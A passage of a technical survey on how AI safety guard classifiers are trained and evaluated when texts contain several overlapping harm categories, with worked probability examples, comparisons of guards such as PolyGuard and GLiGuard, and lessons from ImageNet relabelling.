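PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, is the clearest case of a guard that learned from several categories per text. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1.91 million examples. About 1.47 million come from WildGuardMix and machine translations of it, and the other roughly 430,000 come from real conversations with chatbots. WildGuardMix also contains GLiGuard's training texts.

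Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o both labelled the English texts from WildGuardMix using Llama Guard 3's instructions. Kumar and colleagues settled disagreements between the two models using the dataset's existing verdicts and a third model, Llama 3.1 405B. The third model tended to include borderline categories, so the final labels contain more categories than either of the first two models assigned. Only GPT-4o labelled the real conversations, because Llama Guard 3 performed poorly on languages other than English.

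GLiGuard and PolyGuard were therefore trained on many of the same English texts, but with different labels. A hateful threat in WildGuardTrain has exactly one category in GLiGuard's version and may have two in PolyGuard's. The difference comes entirely from the taxonomy, the labelling models and their instructions.

Kumar and colleagues don't report how many examples have more than one category, but their test results give a lower bound for the test set. They compare the guard's list of categories with the reference list in two ways. Exact match gives a score of 1 if the lists are identical and 0 otherwise. Jaccard similarity gives partial credit:

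$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Jaccard similarity divides the number of categories that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. If the reference labels are "violence, hate" and the guard's output is "hate", the similarity is 0.5. If neither list has more than one category, the similarity is either 0 or 1 and always equals the exact-match score. Any gap between the average similarity and the average exact-match score therefore comes from texts where at least one list has two or more categories.

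| Guard | Prompts, exact match | Prompts, Jaccard | Responses, exact match | Responses, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.98 | 74.59 | 87.24 | 88.37 |
| PolyGuard (largest Qwen version) | 80.87 | 85.44 | 86.67 | 88.79 |

PolyGuard's gap for prompts is 4.57 points. Partial credit is always less than 1, so more than 4.57% of the test prompts must have two or more categories in the reference list or in PolyGuard's answer. If the typical partial match is one category out of two, the share is about 9%. Both percentages count safe prompts in the total, so the share among unsafe prompts is higher.

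Some of those extra categories could be PolyGuard's mistakes, but Llama Guard 3 also has a gap (2.61 points), and Kumar and colleagues observe that it mostly predicts a single category. A guard that predicts only one category can get partial credit only if the reference list has several, so the reference labels for at least some prompts must contain more than one harm.

Llama Guard 3 tends to assign one category per text, which is consistent with the corpus of da Cruz Filho and colleagues, where a later version of Llama Guard almost never assigned two. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B probably supplied most of the second categories in PolyGuard's labels.

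The quality of those categories is uncertain because nobody checked them. Kumar and colleagues recruited three people per item to check 50 items in each of 16 languages, but asked them only about the translation and whether the text was harmful. The 1.47 million examples are also only about 86,000 distinct items, each in 17 languages. The English labels were copied to the translations, so a category missing from an English text is missing from all 17 versions.

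### DuoGuard and Aegis 2.0

DuoGuard can mark a harmful text for several harms at once, but its training method makes its labels harder to assess. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) give it 12 harm categories, each with its own binary cross-entropy loss. They chose this design to improve the guard's performance, and they mainly evaluated whether it separates harmful from harmless text.

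The training data starts with examples from public datasets. A language model then writes new versions in other languages, and the examples that the guard misclassifies join its training data. The writing model has separate instructions for safe and unsafe examples, and neither this split nor the reward depends on the category. Deng and colleagues describe the new text as preserving the original's safe-or-unsafe label, and it presumably keeps the original's categories too. This can produce an extra label rather than a missing one. If the original is hateful and violent but the new version is only hateful, the new version is still labeled violent.

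The description of the training method doesn't include the number of examples labeled with several categories. This number varies widely across public datasets, so it could be large or close to zero here. The model would have the same twelve independent outputs in either case.

Aegis 2.0, a dataset that many developers use to train and test guards, has multi-label annotations, according to Zaratiana and colleagues. When they examined GLiGuard's errors on it, they found that some items are short fragments of longer conversations, such as "Yes, that is the one", which the annotators had apparently labelled unsafe because of the surrounding conversation. If such an item has several labels, some may describe harms elsewhere in the conversation, so the text itself doesn't necessarily contain several harms.

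### What developers do with disagreement

The guards differ most clearly in what their developers do when two labellers assign different categories. Suppose one model labels an item "hate" and another labels it "violence". The process for SafeAtlas-VL images would probably discard the item. Qwen3Guard's vote would keep whichever category more models had assigned. PolyGuard's process would send the item to a third model, which could list both categories.

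When two labellers disagree about a category, one may be wrong or both may be right. Discarding the item or taking a vote assumes that one is wrong. PolyGuard's process allows for both being right, at the risk of adding categories that don't apply.

Qwen3Guard and SafeAtlas-VL both treat disagreement about the verdict as useful information about the text, but they record it differently. The Qwen Team trained stricter and more lenient versions of its guard and labelled texts "controversial" when their verdicts conflicted. For SafeAtlas-VL, Wang and colleagues combined the verdicts of three guards into five levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, and kept each guard's original verdict. Both teams could have treated disagreement about categories in the same way, by keeping every category that a labeller had named.

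| Guard | Year | Who chose the category | Categories per unsafe training example | Output design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | Meta's red team | One | Written list |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | Vote among Qwen models | Apparently one | Written verdict and category |
| PolyGuard | 2025 | Llama Guard 3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B | One or more; share not reported | Written list |
| GLiGuard | 2026 | GPT-4.1 | One | Independent sigmoids |
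| SafeAtlas Guard | 2026 | Image matching, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o | One | One written category; softmax |
| PGuard | 2026 | Alibaba's annotations and public datasets | One per group and segment; share with several not reported | A multi-class classifier per group |
| DuoGuard | 2026 | Public datasets, extended by a language model | One or more; share not reported | Independent sigmoids |

GLiGuard and DuoGuard share an output design but follow different labeling rules, and the same is true of Llama Guard and PolyGuard. To find out whether a guard has learned from overlapping harms, a deployer therefore has to check its training data. PolyGuard's developers promised to release their data, which would let a deployer count the rows with two or more categories. For PGuard, 157,497 of the 228,592 text examples come from Alibaba's own annotations, so an outsider would need the company to publish that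 count.

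## What does a classifier learn when only one of several harms is recorded?

If annotators record only one harm per text, a classifier learns how often they choose each category, which can be much less often than the category applies. A category's marginal probability is the probability that it applies to a text, whether or not others do too. Its picked-label probability is the probability that the annotator records it. These probabilities would be equal if no text contained two harms.

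The probability of a harm can fall between 0 and 1 even for a single prompt, because annotators often have information that the guard lacks. Suppose that 1,000 conversations contain the prompt "How do I make my landlord pay?" The annotators read the whole conversation, but the guard receives only the prompt. The user wants to harass the landlord in 100 conversations, to harass and beat up the landlord in 500, and to cheat the landlord out of money in 400. All 1,000 are harmful. The story is invented, but the proportions come from a counterexample in *A no-regret generalization of hierarchical softmax to extreme multi-label classification* (Wydmuch, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2018), a study of software that tags documents.

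### Picking a harm at random

Some popular text classifiers, including fastText, pick one label at random when a training text has several. Annotators who had no rule and no preference would produce the same kind of data:

| Harms in the conversation | Conversations | Recorded as harassment | Recorded as violence | Recorded as fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Harassment and violence | 500 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
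| Fraud only | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 350 | 250 | 400 |

Harassment applies to 600 conversations, violence to 500 and fraud to 400, so their marginal probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Their picked-label probabilities are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.4, so fraud is the least common of the three harms but the most often picked as the label.

In general, let $S$ be a set of harms that may occur together, $P(S)$ the probability of exactly that set, and $|S|$ the number of harms in it. With $y_j = 1$ if category $j$ is in the set and 0 otherwise, the picked-label probability is

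$$q_j = \sum_{S} P(S)\,\frac{y_j}{|S|}$$

The sum leaves out the empty set, which stands for a safe text. The marginal probability is the same sum without the division by $|S|$.

If the guard outputs only its top category, it will output "fraud", which is correct for 40% of these conversations, whereas "harassment" would have been correct for 60%. Wydmuch and colleagues call this difference of 0.2 the regret, the gap between a classifier's performance and the best possible performance.

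The more often a harm occurs with others, the more its learned probability falls. In this example, fraud always occurs alone, so its probability is unchanged. Violence always occurs with harassment, and its probability falls by half. Harassment sometimes occurs alone, and its probability falls to 58% of its full value. In BeaverTails, keeping one mark per unsafe judgement would delete 41% of the marks, and the categories that usually occur with others would lose the most.

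The recorded labels for the landlord prompt would be the same if 350 conversations had contained only harassment, 250 only violence and 400 only fraud. A developer who has only these labels can't tell whether the harms overlap.

### Following a fixed order

Now suppose the guidelines tell annotators to prioritize violence over harassment and harassment over fraud. Annotators then label all 500 mixed conversations "violence", and the picked-label probabilities are 0.1 for harassment, 0.5 for violence and 0.4 for fraud. Harassment now has the lowest score even though it is the most common harm in these conversations.

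Under a rule like this, $q_j$ is the probability that category $j$ applies and no category above it does. For the top category, this is its marginal probability. The bottom category, such as "criminal planning" in Llama Guard's guidelines, is recorded only for texts that fit no other category. A perfectly trained guard would therefore give "criminal planning" a low score for a text about an armed robbery, however obvious the planning was.

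Annotators without a written rule probably fall between these two cases, since some harms are more striking than others. If they chose violence in four out of five mixed conversations, the probabilities would be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Replacing $1/|S|$ with the probability that annotators choose $j$ from the set $S$ extends the formula to any such habit.

### Why sigmoids don't help

The low scores come from the labels, not from softmax. Sigmoid scores don't have to add up to 1 as softmax scores do, but sigmoids learn the same numbers from the same labels.

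Take the score for violence, $s$. Annotators recorded violence in a fraction $q$ of the conversations, so the average binary cross-entropy for that category is

$$-q \log s - (1-q)\log(1-s)$$

The slope of the average loss is $-q/s + (1-q)/(1-s)$, which is zero only when $s = q$. When the recorded harm is picked at random, $q$ is 0.25. A guard that gives violence its true probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, while a guard that gives 0.25 has a loss of 0.56. Training therefore lowers the score from the correct 0.5 to 0.25. This error comes from the incomplete labels, since Wydmuch and colleagues show that with complete labels the same loss has its minimum at the marginal probability.

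For softmax, the average loss $-\sum_j q_j \log p_j$ is smallest when every $p_j$ equals $q_j$, so the two designs have the same target. Real guards only approximate it, because their training data is limited and they must use the same internal features for many different texts.

The scores can fall even when the text is unambiguous. A guard could in principle identify all three harms in the neighbour prompt with certainty. If annotators had recorded one of the three at random, each sigmoid would still settle at 0.33, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag none of them.

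Whatever rule picks the recorded harm, the harms' probabilities of being picked add up to at most 1, so no two of them can both be above 0.5. This applies to GLiGuard (Zaratiana et al.), whose harm classifier has a separate sigmoid for each category but was trained on one category per text. Apart from an extra loss term that discourages overconfident scores, nothing in its training target would let two harms pass its threshold of 0.5 for the same text. If its training labels had been picked at random, no harm would pass the threshold for the landlord prompt, and GLiGuard would answer with the highest-scoring one, "fraud".

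Guards that write their answers as text have the same target. A language model predicts each word with a softmax over its whole vocabulary, so after it has written "unsafe", the probabilities of the category codes are picked-label probabilities for unsafe texts. After the first code, it either stops or writes a comma and another code. If every training answer stopped there, the best prediction is always to stop. This would explain why the text-writing guard of da Cruz Filho and colleagues never named two categories.

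### Turning several labels into simpler problems

A developer can end up with picked-label probabilities even if annotators recorded every harm. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2019), in *Multilabel reductions*, analyse common ways of splitting a multi-label problem into yes-or-no or choose-one problems, which they call reductions. Each has a different best possible score for the landlord prompt:

| Reduction | Treatment of a text with harassment and violence | Harassment | Violence | Fraud |
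|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-all | A yes-or-no question for every category, with two answered "yes" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Pick-all-labels | Two choose-one examples, one for each harm | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Pick-one-label | One choose-one example, with the harm picked at random | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

One-versus-all is the usual method for sigmoids with complete labels, and it is the only one of these methods whose scores are marginal probabilities. Pick-all-labels turns the 1,000 conversations into 1,500 examples: 600 of harassment, 500 of violence and 400 of fraud. Its scores are the marginal probabilities divided by 1.5, the average number of harms per conversation. They rank the harms correctly but are too low, by an amount that depends on the text. Menon and colleagues give the extreme case of a text to which all $L$ labels certainly apply, where each label gets a score of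 only $1/L$. This is a problem for calibration, because a score of 0.33 could mean that a category is unlikely or that it is one of three certain harms.

The paper also studies versions that divide each text's contribution by its number of labels, so the mixed conversations count as half an example of harassment and half an example of violence. This uses every label and stops texts with many harms from dominating the training. However, its best possible scores are the same as those of pick-one-label, because giving each harm a half-weight has the same average effect as picking one of them at random. The same is true if the developer divides the contributions of the yes-or-no questions.

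In code, the difference can be very small. According to *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss* (2023), pick-all-labels is the default in the cross-entropy function of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Giving that function a label row with two ones produces pick-all-labels. If the developer first divides the row by two so that it sums to 1, the target becomes the picked-label probability, and fraud now ranks first for the landlord prompt.

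Whether that order is wrong depends on the goal. Suppose the guard can name only one category, and its developer wants it to name the largest possible share of each conversation's harms, on average. Answering "harassment" names all the harms in 100 conversations and half of them in 500, for an average of 35%. Answering "fraud" names all the harms in 400, for an average of 40%, so fraud is the better answer by this measure, which is a form of recall. Menon and colleagues prove that one-versus-all and pick-all-labels give the best order for precision, while pick-one-label and the divided versions give the best order for recall. In general, no method can be best for both. A deployer who reads the scores as probabilities, or acts on the named category, will usually want the order that puts the category most likely to be correct first.

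Even marginal probabilities don't show which harms occur together. One cannot tell from 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 alone that violence occurs only with harassment and fraud only by itself. *sigmoidF1* (Bénédict, Koops and colleagues, 2021) criticises reductions for treating labels separately and leaving the number of labels per text to a later threshold. It proposes training on a smooth approximation of F1 instead. Annotators would still have to label every harm, because F1 falls whenever the guard correctly names a harm they left out.

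### When the order survives

Wydmuch and colleagues prove that picking one label at random keeps the categories in the right order if the labels are conditionally independent, meaning that once the text is known, learning that one category applies doesn't change the probability of any other.

The proof compares two categories, $i$ and $j$, where $i$ has the higher marginal probability. Label sets that contain both add the same amount to each score. Every set that contains only $i$ has a partner that contains $j$ in its place and is otherwise identical. The partners have the same number of harms, so picking divides both by the same number. With independent labels, the probability of the set with $i$ minus that of its partner is

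$$c\,\big[m_i(1-m_j) - (1-m_i)\,m_j\big] = c\,(m_i - m_j)$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the marginal probabilities and $c$ is the probability of the rest of the set. The difference is never negative, so $i$ stays ahead of $j$.

If harassment, violence and fraud had the same marginal probabilities as before but were independent, 12% of the conversations would be safe. Random picking would give the three harms scores of 0.37, 0.29 and 0.22, which are in the right order but still far too low. The theorem covers only random picking. If annotators put violence first, these independent harms would score 0.3 for harassment, 0.5 for violence and 0.08 for fraud, so violence would wrongly rank above harassment.

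Wydmuch and colleagues also tested the theorem on artificial data with 32 labels. They compared a fast, tree-shaped version of softmax trained on the pick-one-label target with a similar tree that estimates marginal probabilities. Averaged over 50 runs with independent labels, the top-ranked label was correct in 32.57% of cases for the first method and 32.58% for the second. With dependent labels, the averages were 70.68% and 71.68%, a gap too consistent to be chance. The gap was larger on EUR-Lex, a collection of European Union legal documents with about five labels each, where the first method scored 66.39% and the second 73.19% when both used fastText.

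Harms are often statistically dependent. Anything that fits OpenAI's subcategory for hateful threats also fits its hate category, so the two can't be independent unless the guard assigns one of them a probability of 0 or 1. The harms in the landlord prompt are dependent for a different reason, which is that the prompt has two incompatible readings, each with its own harms.

The order of the harms also stays the same if every text has the same number of them, because random picking then divides every probability by the same number, as Menon and colleagues observe. And if the guard can identify a text's harms with certainty, random picking can't put an absent harm above a present one. Mistakes in the order therefore occur in texts that are ambiguous to the guard, while scores can be too low even in the clearest cases.

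### How weighting can produce a second category

Developers often increase the penalty for missing a category that has few examples. If they multiply it by a weight $w$, the average loss for a category that annotators record with frequency $p$ becomes

$$-w\,p \log s - (1-p)\log(1-s)$$

and its minimum moves from $p$ to

$$s = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

With a weight of 2, training on randomly picked labels gives the landlord prompt scores of 0.52 for harassment, 0.40 for violence and 0.57 for fraud. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard would flag harassment and fraud, which never occur together in these conversations, and miss violence, which occurs in most of the conversations that contain harassment. With a weight of 4, it would flag all three. In both cases the guard outputs several labels without having learned which harms occur together. Raising the weight has the same effect as lowering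 the threshold, because a weighted score passes 0.5 whenever $p$ is above $1/(1+w)$.

*Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021) describes reducing the penalty for the unrecorded categories instead of increasing the penalty for the recorded one.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used such weights in their neural classifiers. Each category's weight was the square root of its ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12. Self-harm had roughly 1,300 examples in a corpus of about 97,000, which would give it a weight of about 8.6. The self-harm score would then pass the threshold of 0.5 for any kind of prompt that the labels mark as self-harm more than about 10% of the time.

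These classifiers sometimes named two or three categories, although almost no training text had two. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute this to the independent thresholds, which allow several categories to pass at once. The thresholds are necessary for this result but can't fully explain it. Without weights, a perfectly trained classifier's scores would add up to at most about 1, so two of them could hardly ever both pass 0.5. The extra categories must therefore come from the weights, from errors in fitting the data, or from both. Some of them may still be correct, because a text that scores high in two categories sometimes contains both.

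### What happens to the verdict

Picking one label doesn't have to damage the verdict. Every harmful text adds exactly one recorded harm, whatever the rule for choosing it, so the picked-label probabilities add up to the probability that the text is harmful:

$$\sum_j q_j = 1 - P(\text{safe})$$

For the landlord prompt, the harm scores add up to 1 with random picking and with the priority rule. In the independent version, they add up to 0.88, which is correct because 12% of those conversations are safe. A softmax can produce a total below 1 only if "safe" is one of its options. Otherwise, its harm scores add up to 1 even for a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe.

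For this purpose, picked-label probabilities are more convenient than marginal ones. The marginal probabilities for the landlord prompt add up to 1.5, and from them we can tell only that the probability of harm is at least 0.6. But the sum of picked-label probabilities is correct only when it includes every category. A deployer who tolerates harassment but blocks violence and fraud would want to block 90% of these conversations, while the picked-label probabilities for violence and fraud add up to 0.65.

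Many systems use the largest category score as the verdict instead. Inan and colleagues did this when they compared Llama Guard with moderation services that report a probability for each category. In the landlord example, the prompt is certain to be harmful, but its largest marginal probability is 0.6 and its largest picked-label probability is 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, a guard trained on complete labels would block the prompt, while one trained on randomly picked labels would let it through.

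The largest score falls further when a prompt is certain to involve several harms. For the neighbour prompt, it falls from 1 with complete labels to 0.33 with randomly picked labels. That is lower than the largest score of a prompt with a 40% chance of being fraudulent that is otherwise safe, so a review queue sorted by largest score would put the possible fraud ahead of the certain threat.

The classifiers of da Cruz Filho and colleagues block a text if its highest category score passes 0.5. Their weights partly compensate for the low scores. Removing the weights from the neural classifier that needs the least compute reduced the share of harmful prompts it blocked from 48.7% to 26.0%. Most of that drop may be unrelated to overlapping harms, since about two thirds of the training texts were safe and every category was rare.

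A separate output for the verdict, such as Llama Guard's first word or GLiGuard's verdict classifier, avoids the problem because its score doesn't depend on how the probability is divided among the categories. Suppose a prompt has a 60% chance of being both hateful and violent and a 40% chance of being safe, and the training labels record hate and violence equally often. GLiGuard's harm classifier would ideally give hate and violence 0.3 each and its "benign" label 0.4. None passes 0.5, so the classifier would choose the highest, "benign". The verdict classifier would give "unsafe" a probability of 0.6, and the combined verdict would be unsafe.

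A deployer whose guard has no separate verdict can add the category scores instead of taking the largest. If the developer used positive weights, the deployer first has to convert each score back with $p = s/(s + w(1-s))$. Otherwise, the weighted scores of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.57 for the landlord prompt would add up to 1.49.

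## Can single-label test data measure a guard fairly?

Missing labels also distort a guard's evaluation, because test sets often follow the same annotation rules as training sets. Suppose the neighbour prompt's only test label is "hateful or violent content". A guard that predicts only that label gets a perfect score, while one that also correctly predicts physical harm and fraud gets two false positives.

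This error can make a better guard look worse. In an invented test set of 400 texts, 100 contain physical harm, but the annotators recorded it in only 60 and chose hate for the other 40. Two guards flag these texts for physical harm:

| Texts | Number | Flags from a guard that names one harm | Flags from a guard that names every harm it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm, recorded | 60 | 54 | 54 |
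| Physical harm, recorded only as hate | 40 | 0 | 36 |
| Other harms only | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Safe | 200 | 2 | 2 |

Measured against the recorded labels, the one-harm guard has a precision of 0.90 (54 of 60 flags) and the other guard 0.56 (54 of 96). Both have a recall of 0.90, so the one-harm guard is not penalized for missing physical harm in 40 texts. With complete labels, its recall would be 0.54, while the other guard's recall would stay at 0.90 and its precision would rise to 0.94.

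Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, show how large the effect can be in real data. They labelled the same 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon twice, first with one category per post and then with as many as applied. They also tested a Llama model on both tasks using in-context learning, which means they put labelled examples in its prompt and did not train it further.

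| Category | Posts, one label each | Posts, several labels allowed | F1, one label | F1, several labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,798 | 1,907 | 0.921 | 0.895 |
| Negative | 755 | 1,202 | 0.639 | 0.859 |
| Toxic | 259 | 532 | 0.563 | 0.837 |
| Spam | 188 | 371 | 0.834 | 0.795 |

A perfect toxicity detector would flag all 532 toxic posts, so its precision on the single-label version could be at most 49%. Only six posts are labeled toxic and have no other label. Much of this overlap comes from the definitions, since "negative" covers anger and frustration, which most toxic posts express.

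The F1 scores for toxic and negative posts are much higher when several labels are allowed. With one label, only the category the annotators had chosen counted as correct, even when a post fit two, and the model often confused toxic with negative. But the instructions and examples changed along with the labels, and a high F1 is easier to reach when a category is more common, so the test labels may not explain the whole difference. The score for spam fell, perhaps because 200 of the 371 spam posts are also labelled benign and are probably borderline cases.

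### One-versus-all and one-versus-benign

Inan and colleagues scored guards by category in two ways. In one-versus-all scoring, which they used for Llama Guard, texts recorded under the target category are positives and all other texts are negatives, including those with other harms. One-versus-benign scoring leaves out the texts recorded under other harms, so the only negatives are safe texts.

The Llama Guard paper used one-versus-benign for commercial moderation services whose fixed categories didn't match Llama Guard's. The paper warns that this method may remove the hardest negatives and give "optimistic results". The services therefore had the easier test, but they still scored lower than Llama Guard in every category. Mismatched categories also prevented da Cruz Filho and colleagues from comparing their guards with several others by category.

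When harms overlap, each method has a different fault. The table below gives F1 scores for physical harm in the invented test set. It adds a third guard, which flags all 200 harmful texts and two safe ones:

| Guard | One-versus-all | One-versus-benign | Complete labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names one harm | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Names every harm it finds | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Flags every harmful text | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

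One-versus-all counts the 40 texts with unrecorded physical harm as negatives, so the guard that finds most of them scores lower than the one that finds none. One-versus-benign drops those 40 texts, which removes the unfair penalty but also any credit for finding the second harm, so the first two guards tie. The guard that can't distinguish physical harm from any other harm scores best, because this test contains no other harms.

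A developer can avoid both faults by writing negatives that are harmful but lack the target harm. *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes a guard that answers yes-or-no questions about a policy, uses such a test with 52 narrow categories. A language model writes one text with the target harm and another with a related harm instead. For physical violence, for example, the second text is about a kidnapping. A guard that flags everything harmful will fail this test. The negatives are correctly labeled if the language model followed its instructions, though a kidnapping with no physical harm is probably hard to write. But each text is meant to fit exactly one category, so the test can't show whether a guard finds two harms in the same text.

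Another solution is to judge each text separately under each policy. *CoPE* (2025) describes a content-labelling model evaluated this way on seven kinds of harm, including harassment, violent threats and drug sales. The correct label depends on the policy as well as the text, so a text that breaks two policies can count as a positive under both.

### Why safe-or-unsafe benchmarks hide the problem

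Most public comparisons of guards avoid the false-positive penalty by scoring only the verdict of safe or unsafe. A guard that labels the neighbour prompt unsafe is scored as correct, whether it names one harm, three harms or the wrong harm. Inan and colleagues compared overall verdicts using each service's highest category score, without checking whether that category was correct.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that can output several harm categories, although its training examples each have one primary category and never demonstrate naming a second. For benchmarks, the developers reduce the guard's answers to safe or unsafe, so the results can't show whether it ever names a second harm correctly.

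### What happened when researchers relabelled ImageNet

Researchers seem to have checked the labels of ImageNet more often than those of any public guard benchmark. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that they have used for over a decade to compare image classifiers. Its validation set has 50,000 images, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that the label usually comes from the search term used to find the image. Annotators then confirmed that the object was present but were not asked what else was in the picture.

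Estimates of the share of images that need several labels vary widely. Volkov and colleagues list four earlier re-annotations that found 11.0%, 14.9%, 18.3% and 21.6%, while their own found 33.3%. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each person looked, so they limited the task to objects that stand out. Even careful relabelling leaves room for disagreement. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) found that more than one study had reviewed 57.2% of the validation images, but only 33% of all validation images had identical labels in every study that reviewed them.

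Volkov and colleagues then tested ten models on the original and new labels. For the new labels, they counted a model's answer as correct if it matched any label on the image. The two best models and the three worst kept their ranks, but all five in between moved:

| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Rank | Accuracy, new labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07% | 3 | 88.23% | 5 |
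| SigLIP 2, larger version | 86.74% | 4 | 88.99% | 3 |
| DINOv3 | 86.49% | 5 | 87.69% | 7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.82% | 6 | 88.43% | 4 |
| SigLIP | 84.87% | 7 | 87.86% | 6 |

These models' scores were already close, so small changes reordered them. The three general-purpose models that can read images, including GPT-5.4, gained the most, at 5 to 6 points each. The gap between GPT-5.4 and the best model shrank from 18.8 points to 13.7. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of up to 10.8 points for such models in an earlier relabelling of 625 classes. The gains come partly from correcting wrong labels, which were about 12% of the originals, and not only from adding missing ones.

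Models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained the least, probably because they had already learned which object its labels tend to name. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, tested this by calculating the score of an imaginary classifier that knows every correct label for an image and picks one at random. For images labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor and a keyboard, it would match the original label 29.9% of the time. Two of the best real models matched it 71.1% of the time. Since the imaginary classifier already recognises every object, the real models must have scored higher by learning patterns in how the images were labelled.

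Guards can gain the same advantage. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on a random quarter of the data their red team had labelled, so a guard that had learned which harm the team usually picked would score well. Another developer's guard might recognise the same harms but report a different one from the team's pick, and would score lower.

Single-label scores can also exaggerate differences between test sets. Image classifiers do worse on ImageNetV2, which replicates the ImageNet validation set with new images, than on the original. Researchers had taken this to mean that the models generalise poorly. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) compared 315 models on both sets. With one correct label per image, accuracy was roughly 6 to 14 points lower on the newer set. When any valid label counted as correct, the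 gap was 0 to 11 points, and for 78 models it was below 1 point.

They attribute much of the original gap to overlap, since about 48% of the newer images had several labels, compared with 16% of the older ones. But these figures come from two annotation projects. An earlier study of 1,000 images from each set found rates of 34.4% and 30.0%, so the annotators' instructions may explain part of the apparent difference.

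### Why accepting any valid label is lenient

Counting any valid label as correct removes the penalty for choosing a different harm than the annotator did. But it checks only the guard's first answer, and the more harms a text has, the easier it is to get one right. A guard that labelled the neighbour prompt "hateful or violent content" would be scored as correct, but with that label, the crime fiction platform that allows violent language and blocks plans to injure someone would still let the prompt through.

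Beyer and colleagues, who introduced this measure for ImageNet, found that models' second and third answers were much less accurate than their first. Anzaku and colleagues tested the same ability on images made by pasting two to nine cut-out objects onto a black background. They allowed each model as many answers as the image had labels. One model that ranked 81st on the original ImageNet labels ranked 10th on this test, so ranking models by their first answers can be a poor guide to which model finds every object.

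Volkov and colleagues also call the any-label rule "permissive". As a stricter test, they cropped the images so that each crop contained exactly one labelled object, and accuracy fell by about 10 to 14 points. Some of that drop may come from the lost background. Text can rarely be divided this way. In the neighbour prompt, for example, no cut would separate the hatred from the threat.

Labels that seem complete can also prove incomplete as models improve. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by a strong model on a version of ImageNet that already allowed several labels. In 298 cases (44%), the five reviewers decided that the answer was correct or unclear, or that the original label was at fault. After the review, the model's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. No earlier model had given 221 of the 676 answers for those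 images, and in 140 of these cases the reviewers accepted the answer or found the original label wrong.

A guard's evaluators could use the same method and review only the flags that disagree with the recorded labels. In the invented test set, they would check 42 flags from the guard that names every harm it finds, and 36 would be correct. This would correct the guard's measured precision but not its measured recall, because reviewers would never see a harm that every guard had missed.

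### Metrics for several labels

Once a test set has complete labels, the evaluator must decide how much credit to give a partly correct answer. Suppose a guard finds two of the three harms in the neighbour prompt and names nothing else. It scores 0 on subset accuracy, another name for exact match, and 2/3 on Jaccard similarity. Its Hamming loss, the share of yes-or-no decisions that are wrong, is 1/15, or 0.07, because it missed one of the 15 categories.

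In the multi-label test of Zhang and colleagues, the Llama model had a subset accuracy of 0.707, an average Jaccard score of 0.831 and a Hamming loss of 0.090. To judge these numbers, it helps to know how a useless model would do. The published label counts are enough to calculate the scores of one that calls every post benign:

| Metric | Llama model | "Benign" for every post |
|---|---|---|
| Subset accuracy (higher is better) | 0.707 | 0.479 |
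| Jaccard score (higher is better) | 0.831 | 0.556 |
| Hamming loss (lower is better) | 0.090 | 0.267 |

The Llama model is clearly better, but a model that detects no harm still gets almost half of the label sets exactly right. The model that detects no harm would score even higher in ordinary traffic, where most texts are safe. Evaluators can avoid this problem by also reporting the metrics for harmful texts alone.

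Mean average precision measures how well the guard ranks texts, so it needs no threshold. For each category, the evaluator sorts the texts by category score and finds the positions $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$ of the $n$ positive texts. The average precision is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

and the mean over all categories is the final score. Kou and colleagues use it for their multi-label test sets. It is a common way of estimating the area under the precision-recall curve, the measure that Inan and colleagues report.

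Missing labels can lower a guard's score even when the metric is based on ranking. Suppose a guard correctly ranks three texts with physical harm at the top, but annotators recorded that harm only in the second and third. Its average precision falls from 1 to $(1/2 + 2/3)/2$, or 0.58.

An operator who blocks or routes by category needs the F1 score for each category, since an average can hide a total failure in one of them. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) gives an extreme example from a Polish test set in which 97% of the texts are labelled as crime. A classifier that labels every text as crime, and never as any of the other four categories, has a micro-F1 of 0.910. Its macro-F1 would be about 0.2, because four of the five scores are zero. But macro-F1 is sensitive to single texts here, because only four texts in the test split are labelled vulgar, and finding one more of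 them raises that category's recall by 25 percentage points.

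## What happens to a guard trained on one harm per text?

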